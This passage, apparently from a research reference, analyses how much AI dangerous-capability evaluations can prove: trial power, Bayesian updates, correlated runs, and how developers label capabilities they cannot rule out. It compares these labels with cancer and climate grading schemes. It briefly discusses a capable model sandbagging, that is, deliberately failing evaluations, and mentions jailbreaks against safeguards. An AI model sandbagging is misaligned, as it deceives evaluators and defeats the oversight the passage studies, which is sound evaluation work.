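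The trial was uninformative on this endpoint because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, they calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%. By the usual formula, it would take about 350 people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate itself, to 13.2%, with 90% power.

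Other outcomes favoured the models more. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The gap was wider among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks because they considered each to reflect a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks would have set the significance threshold at 0.0125, and neither result would have met it. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked.

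Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. (The interval for the main endpoint also ends at 2.62, but it is for a different quantity.) For completing the three central tasks, the pooled estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

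For these models and users, the pooled estimate comes close to ruling out a threefold or larger improvement on a typical task. It doesn't rule out a doubling, no effect, or a small negative effect. The interval ends just below 2.8, the limit Anthropic once set for acceptable uplift in a written planning exercise, but the same ratio might represent a different level of risk in a laboratory.

The pooled estimate deserves less weight than a planned one because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded. But they also tried several other models, and the pooled results were broadly similar.

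There are also limits to how far the result generalises. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More practised users might have got more help from the same models, which are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their study also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

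Counting completed steps helped because they are more common than complete successes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes a similar point about scoring rules, which can get more information from the same number of trials if they also count partial successes. But partial success is less closely tied to the harm, since an AI model may get many novices through the early steps and none through the last one.

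### How far should a null result move a belief?

To work out the probability that a model has a capability, evaluators need a starting probability, how often the test detects the capability in models that have it, and how often it gives a false alarm in models that don't. A significance test doesn't give this probability.

Suppose there is a 30% chance before testing that a model has the capability, and the test detects the capability 60% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 1,000 models, 300 have the capability, and the test misses 120 of them. The other 700 don't have it, and 665 of them produce a null result. So 120 of the 785 null results, or about 15%, come from models that have the capability.

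This halves the probability, but 15% is still high for a capability that could cause severe harm. For one null result to bring it below 5%, a test with the same false-alarm rate would have to detect the capability at least 89% of the time. A positive result would have raised the probability to about 84%, so this test is better at confirming the capability than at ruling it out.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. The same null result would lower a probability of 10% to about 4.5%, and one of 60% to about 39%. Two experts can therefore agree about a test and still disagree about whether the model is safe. Publishing the detection and false-alarm rates at least lets each of them update their own estimate.

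A result changes the probability that a capability is present according to its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the capability is present divided by its probability if the capability is absent. For the null result above, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies this to a benchmark of 520 prompts that produces no harmful output. When comparing a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, which would lower a 30% probability of the higher rate only to about 25%.

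The same clean result is far stronger evidence about more common harms. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the result makes the odds of 1% about 14 times lower. Even one harmful output among the 520 would make those odds about seven times lower, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

That holds only when the question is how often something happens. If the question is whether a model can do something at all, one genuine success that others can reproduce nearly settles it, and 519 failures do little to weaken that evidence.

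By the same paper's calculation, if a harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve its odds relative to a rate half as high. For harms that rare, a more discriminating test is a better option. In one of the paper's invented examples, a skilled red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.90, or one ninth, and the 30% probability falls to about 4.5%. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs 0.1% of the time.

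A campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones provides no evidence about whether a given model is dangerous. Evaluators can estimate the first rate by trying their methods on a model already known to have a similar capability, and the second by trying them on a much weaker model.

### What more runs cannot repair

These calculations assume independent runs. Suppose evaluators make ten attempts at each of six tasks, and all 60 runs fail. If the runs are independent, the upper bound is just under 5%. If the ten attempts at each task always come out the same way, there are effectively only six observations, and the bound is 39%. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, the standard adjustment treats the 60 runs as about 11, which gives a bound of about 24%. Adding a hundred attempts at the same six tasks would barely lower the bound, so the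 evaluators need more tasks.

Repeating the Bayesian update has the same weakness. A second null result from an independent test would lower the probability from 15% to about 7%. But if the evaluators rerun the first test with the same prompts and the same broken search tool, a capable model is likely to fail again for the same reason, so the probability should hardly change.

A larger sample can't fix a poor proxy either, because the bound applies to success on the proxy. Possible weak elicitation also limits how far failed runs can lower the probability that the model is capable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that evaluators have set up their tools so badly that even a capable model would fail every run. Then a capable model will fail every run at least 20% of the time, whether they make 59 runs or 59,000. If the evaluators start with a 30% probability that the model is capable, no number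 of failures can bring it below about 8%.

The floor is still 8% if the 20% is the chance that a capable model sandbags. The numerical bounds limit how often a model succeeds under the conditions of the test, not what it could do, so they don't contradict Barnett and Thiergart. To get below 8%, evaluators would have to reduce the 20%, for instance by checking that a model known to have the capability passes with the same tools and prompts.

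## What do developers say now when they cannot decide?

A developer that cannot tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold must still decide whether to release it, and with what safeguards. The phrase it then publishes, such as "precautionary and provisional" or "treated as High", may describe the evidence, the decision, or both. Readers need to know which, because a developer can have good reasons to apply strong safeguards to a model that probably lacks the capability.

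### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 it released all its models under ASL-2, which includes training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 adds defences against more sophisticated attackers, but not against states that target the company directly. A model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

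Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) put the burden of proof on the company to show that a model was safe. To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the Capability Threshold, even after other people improved it with widely available methods. It had to map the main threat models and present strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources had failed to elicit those skills, and to forecast how much test results might improve before the next full round of testing. If it could not make this case, Anthropic committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

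Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's statistical test puts the burden in the same place. Anthropic's rule is cautious, but it treats a model that is almost certainly dangerous the same as one that is merely hard to clear. Anthropic says in a footnote to the policy that there may be a substantial period when models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still can't rule out the risk.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3, although the company had not found that the model had passed the threshold. In the launch statement, which Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic called the decision "precautionary and provisional" and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

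Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 once it could not rule the capability out. According to its announcement, its policy requires the higher standard for any model that the company has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The word "precautionary" may suggest that Anthropic could have chosen otherwise, as may the announcement's statement that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution".

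Anthropic had also chosen the stronger protections before it could have known how Opus 4 would do in the final tests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get these protections, even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were required and to start improving them early. So Opus 4 would probably have launched under ASL-3 even if its test results had been somewhat more reassuring.

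As a result of the decision, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor prompts and answers and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. It offered rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access. These measures required a moderate amount of extra computing and blocked some questions from legitimate users.

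Anthropic's announcement also said that the company "may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Readers could tell from the word "provisional" that the question was still open, but Anthropic gave no date for reaching a conclusion and named no test that would decide the matter.

### What the tests of Opus 4 found

One of the main tests was the bioweapon planning trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed no other human uplift trial. Participants had up to two days to write their plans, which the consultancy Deloitte graded. Those with only internet access averaged 25% ± 13%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. On the same rubric, the uplift from Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been 1.53 times.

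Opus 4's result was within Anthropic's boundary for acceptable risk, a ratio of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". This was sensible because the groups were small. If the plus-or-minus figures are margins of error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3. But the same reasoning applies to Claude Sonnet 4, whose range also extended well past 2.8, and Anthropic judged that it did not meet the ASL-3 bar. Anthropic had other evidence that Sonnet 4 was weaker, but it did not say how close to 2.8 was too close.

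At the upper boundary, Anthropic considered a fivefold uplift a sign of significant additional risk. But the internet group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with the model would have produced only a fourfold uplift, assuming the rubric stops at 100%. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore clear Opus 4 or leave the question open, but it probably could not confirm the danger by Anthropic's own criteria.

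Other tests in the system card gave conflicting results:

| Test | Anthropic's boundary | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant risk | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Expert level on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions |
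| Laboratory skills (multiple choice) | Human level on all four parts | Three of four parts |

Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on one of the virology tasks, although this was its best result in five attempts. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the knowledge questions, but Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Deloitte's red-teamers saw substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but they also found critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical mistakes.

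The phrase "unable to rule out" thus covered small samples, weak proxies and conflicting results. Anthropic published many of the scores beside their thresholds, so outsiders can see the conflicts, but it withheld some thresholds and results that it considered too sensitive.

### OpenAI's "High"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI can release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

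OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. Under the framework, the group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for further research. This list doesn't include treating a model as High without finding that it is, but the list isn't exhaustive, and staff are also supposed to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The default is also less strict than Anthropic's was. If a model's automated test scores stay below levels OpenAI chose in advance, the group may conclude that the model isn't High and recommend no further action.

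OpenAI went beyond this default in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm.

The tests showed only modest progress. ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors on virology troubleshooting questions. At finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the other OpenAI models shown but lower than the median PhD scientist, who scored 42%. The clearest gain was on ten very hard biology questions from SecureBio that depended on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

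OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. The experts thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, whom it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the experts' strongest finding was mostly about people with more experience than that.

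The accumulation of small improvements decided the matter. OpenAI explained that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that several increases that look minor in isolation could together push a model over the threshold. Anthropic has a similar worry, which it calls "frog-boiling". For this reason, when a new model scores about the same as the last one on its creative biology questions, Anthropic counts the result as only weak evidence against a capability. OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to clear each model merely because it resembles its predecessor, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies or how close its models had come to it.

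The second precautionary decision concerned cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model High in this area if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had described two earlier programming models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but not High. For GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold" but was taking a precautionary approach because it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model was capable enough.

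This statement is more informative than the one about ChatGPT agent. A developer without definitive evidence of a capability might have strong evidence against it, so it needs to add that it can't rule the capability out to make clear that the question is open. With ChatGPT agent, readers had to infer that the question was open from the remark about models on the cusp.

OpenAI repeated the full explanation for gpt-5-thinking's biology rating, but its later descriptions gave less information about the evidence. The introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card says only that the model "is being treated as High capability on biology", like other recent models. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the model the company's first general-purpose model with "mitigations for High capability in Cybersecurity", which describes the safeguards but not whether the model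 needs them.

The distinction between confirming a capability and being unable to rule it out also gets lost when people talk about these decisions. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. A reader who saw only Altman's post would reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had confirmed the capability.

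### Warning lines below the danger level

Some evaluators set a lower threshold that they expect a model to cross before it becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. An alert warns the company that a model may be close to a critical level, so that it can examine the model more closely before it gets there. The alert is not a finding that the model has reached that level.

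A score below the alert threshold is some evidence that the model lacks the capability, if the elicitation was good. A score above it doesn't settle whether the model has the capability. After looking more closely, the company might conclude that the model is still well short of the critical level, or it might be unable to tell, as thezvi reported of several thresholds for Gemini 4 Argon. Readers who learn only that a model triggered an alert can't distinguish these outcomes.

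In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 18 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It uses three risk zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine release with continuous monitoring. Models that cross a "yellow line", an early warning, need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend its development or release until the risk has been adequately reduced.

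The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line, but for biological and chemical risks it was "unable to rule out the possibility of most models residing in the yellow zone". It said that firmer claims would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. This is weaker than Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out Opus 4 having reached the threshold for serious concern, because the yellow zone begins at a warning line set well before that point.

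The laboratory excluded the red zone even though it still needed detailed threat modelling to decide between green and yellow. The two claims are compatible, because a model can be clearly below the boundary of the red zone and still be hard to place relative to the lower boundary between green and yellow. But for biology and chemistry, the exclusion of red is probably less certain than the plain wording suggests.

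The laboratory's overview table also hides uncertainty by reducing the zones to symbols. It gives hazardous biological knowledge the same mark as persuasion and manipulation, an area in which the laboratory placed most models in the yellow zone outright. Readers cannot tell from the table alone whether a mark represents a positive finding or a failure to rule something out. Other companies built all 18 models, so a yellow rating triggered safeguards only if those companies chose to act on it.

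### Why act before the answer is in?

OpenAI's Boaz Barak said the company couldn't be sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from the biosecurity organisation NTI, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence. The case for that classification does not depend on the capability being likely.

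Suppose the developer of Model A must decide whether to add stronger safeguards before release. It should add them if their expected benefit is greater than their cost:

probability of the capability × loss if it goes unguarded × share of the loss prevented > cost of the safeguards

Suppose the loss would be $2 billion, and safeguards costing $20 million would prevent half the loss. The safeguards are worth $1 billion if Model A has the capability and nothing if it doesn't. The developer breaks even when the probability that Model A has the capability is $20 million / $1 billion, or 2%.

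A developer that puts the probability at 3% should therefore act, and so should one that puts it at 90%. If both announce that they are treating the model as High, readers learn only that each puts the probability above the 2% break-even point. In practice they learn even less, because developers don't usually publish the numbers that determine that point. It would be 10% if the safeguards prevented only a tenth of the loss, and 0.2% if the loss were ten times larger. Cheaper safeguards also lower it, so as a developer gets better at building narrow, inexpensive ones, readers can infer less about the model from their use.

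Applying safeguards may benefit the developer even if the model turns out to be harmless. Anthropic, for instance, wanted practice in running its ASL-3 protections. If that practice is worth 10 in the example, the break-even probability falls to 1%. If it is worth more than 20, the developer should apply the safeguards whatever the test results.

The calculation also helps explain why precautionary safeguards can stay in place for so long. In an earlier example, a null result lowered the probability from 30% to 15%, which is still more than seven times the break-even level. Even the 8% floor, which came from the possibility that the tools were faulty, is four times that level, so a developer in that position should keep the safeguards until it has better evidence that its tests work.

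One objection is that a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any precaution. If the developer puts the loss at 20 million instead of 2,000, it should act at a probability of two in a million. This is a weakness of the method, so the estimated loss needs as much scrutiny as the estimated probability. But Anthropic and OpenAI were not relying on tiny probabilities. Both had models that did well on some relevant tests, and they could add safeguards without withdrawing their products.

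More seriously, acting early reduces the developer's incentive to find out the truth. If no plausible result would push the probability below 2%, an expensive laboratory trial can't change what the developer does, so the developer has little reason to pay for it. Other people may still need the answer. Suppose a government is considering a restriction that would also prevent half the loss but would cost 400. It should act only if the probability is above 40%, so it needs to know whether the developer's estimate is 3% or 90%, but the developer could report "Treated as High" in either case.

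### Which labels leave the evidence visible?

The labels differ most in whether a reader who sees nothing else can tell that the question is still open:

| Model | What the label includes about the evidence | What it triggers | Can readers tell that the question is open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not shown to have passed the threshold, and not ruled out | ASL-3 protections | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | No definitive evidence of the capability | High safeguards | Only by inference |
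| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | No definitive evidence, and not ruled out | High safeguards | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, biology | Nothing in the introduction | High safeguards | No |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, cybersecurity | Nothing in the introduction | High safeguards | No |
| A model that triggers a Google DeepMind alert | A test score above a warning line | Closer assessment | Only if Google reports what followed |
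| Models in the Shanghai study, biology and chemistry | Yellow zone not ruled out | Nothing directly | Yes in the text, no in the overview table |

The statements about Opus 4 and about GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity are the best of these, because they address both whether the capability was confirmed and whether it was ruled out. Such statements can be short. Anthropic later summarised the Opus 4 decision in one sentence, saying that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could help people with basic science backgrounds to develop weapons. OpenAI could easily have kept a similar clause in its later introductions.

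Even clear statements confuse some readers. A commenter discussing *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted Anthropic's explanation but was still unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one treated as if it had. The confusion is understandable, since Anthropic's policy prescribed the same protections for both. But the difference matters to someone who wants to know what the model can do or whether the protections might later be removed.

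News reports can also make a danger seem confirmed. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented the precautionary treatment of ChatGPT agent as a warning in its headline, although the article itself said that the model "might" raise the risk. OpenAI had in effect announced both stronger safeguards and a lack of definitive evidence, and the safeguards were more newsworthy.

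None of these labels indicates how likely the developer thinks the capability is. Anthropic's detailed results and OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent let outsiders make their own rough estimate. Without such results, even a careful "we cannot rule it out" could mean that the developer thinks the capability is very unlikely or very likely.

It can also be unclear whether a developer has taken the precautions its framework requires. OpenAI's framework requires a High model to have both safeguards against misuse and security controls that meet its High standard. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a critical review of the system card, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had those security controls in place. The reviewer adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

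## How do other fields grade unsettled hazards, and what carries over?

Developers' labels rarely show whether the evidence points toward or away from a dangerous capability, or how good that evidence is. Other fields have graded unsettled hazards for decades. Drug regulators follow up signals of possible side effects, and astronomers publish warnings about asteroids. The schemes used for cancer and climate are the most useful here because both have detailed written rules for combining weak or conflicting evidence.

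### How the cancer agency combines evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, grades suspected causes of cancer. The preamble that governs its work (IARC, 2019) defines a cancer hazard as something capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. IARC grades only the strength of the evidence for a hazard, and it does so even when the risk appears low.

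Experts separately grade three streams of evidence: studies of people, studies of animals, and mechanistic evidence about how the agent acts in the body, such as whether it damages DNA. Human evidence is "sufficient" if it establishes a causal link. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the experts can't rule out chance, bias or confounding (a third factor that explains the association) with reasonable confidence.

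Three findings count towards a grade below the top one: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence that the agent has the key characteristics of known carcinogens. The usual rules are:

| Group | Label | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient human evidence, or sufficient animal evidence plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
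| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of the three findings, one of them involving exposed people or human cells |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of the three findings |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Almost everything else |

An agent whose only evidence is limited human evidence therefore goes into Group 2B. Sufficient animal evidence would normally move it to 2A. The experts can depart from the rules in exceptional cases if they explain why. According to *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer*, IARC has placed 135 agents in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A and 329 in Group 2B, so "possibly" is the most common of these three verdicts.

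IARC writes that a Group 3 grade, "not classifiable", "is not a determination of non-carcinogenicity or overall safety", and that it often means there are large gaps in the research. But the group also includes well-studied agents with inconclusive or even reassuring results. If good studies of an agent show no carcinogenic activity, the experts may add a sentence saying so, but the grade is still 3.

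### Why "probably not carcinogenic" disappeared

IARC used to have a Group 4 for agents that were "probably not carcinogenic to humans". By 2019 it contained one chemical, caprolactam, while Group 3, for unclassifiable agents, contained 499, according to *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately* (2019). If the one-quarter estimate in that paper's title is right, about 125 agents in Group 3 belonged in Group 4.

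IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommended merging Group 4 into Group 3. The advisers noted that the public misunderstood the category, and that IARC reviews an agent only if there is already some reason to suspect it, so there is almost always some evidence of a hazard. A definitive finding of no hazard would also require assurance that studies had covered every susceptible population, type of exposure and kind of cancer, which the advisers considered nearly impossible to get.

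The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, objected that IARC would now judge a chemical either to be a carcinogen or, if the data were very weak, to be "not classifiable". The council has an interest in a category that clears chemicals, but its complaint has some merit. If a scheme has no category for the absence of a hazard, a manufacturer (or an AI developer) can't get credit for good evidence of safety.

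IARC kept a narrower version of the verdict. When experts grade the human or animal evidence, they can still find "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity". For human evidence, this requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of known exposures, agree with one another, and leave little room for an effect. The finding applies only to the cancers, populations, exposures and lengths of observation in those studies. Limiting the verdict seems to address the advisers' last worry better than dropping it, because a claim with stated limits doesn't need evidence about everything outside them.

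### Aspartame in 2023

In July 2023 IARC placed aspartame, a sweetener in many diet drinks, in Group 2B. The evidence was limited in all three streams, and the human evidence concerned one type of liver cancer. On the same day a separate committee on food additives, JECFA, kept its acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. According to IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), a 70 kg adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed that limit, assuming no aspartame from other food.

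These conclusions are consistent because IARC considered whether aspartame can cause cancer at all, while JECFA considered how much people can safely consume. The joint press release explained this difference, but some coverage still presented the grade as a statement of risk. In the subheading of *Aspartame Declared ‘Possible’ Carcinogen. Here’s What That Really Means*, Scientific American wrote that the sweetener "poses a possible risk of liver cancer". The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, introduced IARC's groups as a way of "classifying the risk that something causes cancer", and quoted its own expert as saying that the level of risk, which IARC had not estimated, was low.

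Cyprus Mail's *The WHO warning on the popular sweetener has released a media storm* (2023) described the two panels' roles correctly but quoted a pharmacologist who said the risk would increase at around 15 drinks a day, which is close to the top of JECFA's range. However, an acceptable daily intake is an amount a committee considers safe, and the danger doesn't necessarily start just above it.

Nine months later, Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues surveyed 1,520 people in Sweden (*Mind the uncertainties*, 2026). Of these, 45.3% thought artificial sweeteners increase the risk of cancer, and another 24.2% didn't know. Only 17.4% thought using a mobile phone does, although the radio waves phones emit are also in Group 2B. The researchers asked about sweeteners in general, and their results don't show that the 2023 announcement caused the worry. But the gap between sweeteners and phones suggests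 that people's beliefs depend on much besides the official grade.

Experts also disagreed about the grade. Food Safety News' *International agency says aspartame is possibly carcinogenic but FDA disagrees* reports that the FDA saw significant shortcomings in the studies IARC relied on. This dispute was about the hazard itself, so separating hazard from risk could not resolve it.

### The climate panel's two scales

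The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports confidence and likelihood separately. Under its 2010 guidance note, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings and some judgment to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The note says that confidence is not a probability.

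Likelihood is a probability. Each term has a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The panel needs both scales because the same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that its chance of landing heads is 50%. Someone who has never seen the coin, and suspects it is bent, might also say 50%, but a few tosses could change that estimate a lot. For this reason, the panel attaches a likelihood only to findings in which it has high confidence, unless it says otherwise.

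Readers don't reliably use the panel's definitions. In a 2009 experiment by David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, 223 people read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities they conveyed. Their estimates differed significantly from the official ranges, even when they had those ranges available. A later study in 24 countries found that people tend to read the terms as less extreme than the panel intends, so they take "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numerical range next to the word helped.

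The people who write such phrases may not agree on what they mean either. In a 1964 essay, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled an official estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He asked the colleagues who had approved that wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A developer's safety committee could likewise agree that it "cannot rule out" a capability without noticing that its members disagree about how likely the capability is.

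But numbers may not spread as well as words. Chen, Luo and colleagues studied 1,863 posts about aspartame and other sweeteners on the Chinese platform Weibo (*Improving the communication of uncertainty in food safety on social media*, 2026). Posts that mainly conveyed uncertainty in technical terms, such as ranges and probabilities, got fewer likes and retweets. The study can't show that the framing caused this, but it is a reason to put the number inside a short label, so that people who repeat the label are more likely to repeat the number too.

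### What carries over to AI

Separating evidence from risk and action carries over well. A capability grade should reflect how strong the evidence is that a model can do something. How much harm would follow also depends on how many people have access, what safeguards they face and what else they would need to cause it. For aspartame, publishing the judgments on evidence and risk together didn't prevent confusion, but readers who looked could find both.

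Evaluators could also adapt IARC's rule for combining evidence by treating trials with people, automated tests and expert red-teaming as three streams, and expecting at least two to agree before moving a grade far from "unresolved". But AI tests can share a fault, such as a broken search tool, so two results should count as separate support only if the tests behind them are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

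IARC's pace does not carry over to AI models. IARC announces its topics about a year before the experts meet. It classified acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, in Group 2B in 1998 and moved it to Group 1 only in its next evaluation, which AIHA's *IARC* (2025) reported 27 years later. Acrylonitrile did not change in that time, but a developer may replace an AI model within months, so a grade for a model needs a date and the name of the build.

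Aspartame is also the same molecule in every can, but what users can get from an AI model depends on its tools and safeguards. The grade therefore has to apply to a fully specified hypothesis, like the one about growing yeast.

Independence is harder to copy. IARC publishes participants' names and declared interests about two months before a meeting, and bars experts with a disqualifying conflict of interest from taking part in the evaluation. They can attend as "invited specialists", who contribute knowledge but don't draft the sections that interpret the cancer data. AI developers often run the tests and grade the results for products they sell. It would be sensible to give them the invited specialist's role, so that they explain their tests and provide access while outsiders choose the grade. The outsiders would need to see results that the developer can't safely publish, whereas IARC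 uses only evidence that can be public.

Climate scientists also have long records and physical models to support many of their probabilities. Nobody has a long record of similar AI models whose dangerous capabilities were eventually confirmed or ruled out. The IPCC allows probabilities based on expert judgment, so a probability can be meaningful without frequency data. But an evaluator who gives a hypothesis a 20% probability should present that figure as a judgment, with a range, and explain its basis. Evaluators can check such judgments by seeing whether about a fifth of the hypotheses given 20% turn out to be true, but only if enough of them are eventually settled.

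### A status scale for AI evaluations

The following scale is this reference's own synthesis of these ideas. Nobody has tested it. It grades one hypothesis at a time.

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Untested | Nobody has run a test that bears on the hypothesis |
| Unresolved, leaning towards present | There is test evidence, and the probability that the hypothesis is true is above about two thirds |
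| Unresolved, no lean | There is test evidence, and the probability is between about one third and two thirds |
| Unresolved, leaning towards absent | There is test evidence, and the probability is below about one third |
| Confirmed | A valid test met a rule-in criterion that evaluators fixed in advance |
| Ruled out within stated limits | A valid test met a rule-out criterion fixed in advance, for a named build, set of tools, group of users and date |

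The scale's boundaries at one third and two thirds come from the IPCC's "about as likely as not". Its idea of a lean has a precedent in cancer research. Brynskog and colleagues note that the World Cancer Research Fund, a charity that grades evidence on diet and cancer, divides its weak evidence into "limited–suggestive", which points in a direction, and "limited–no conclusion", which doesn't. The scale also separates no research from inconclusive research, which IARC puts together in Group 3, and it brings back a verdict of absence, with limits.

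If the test used a proxy, the last two statuses apply only to success on the proxy unless separate evidence links the proxy to the real task.

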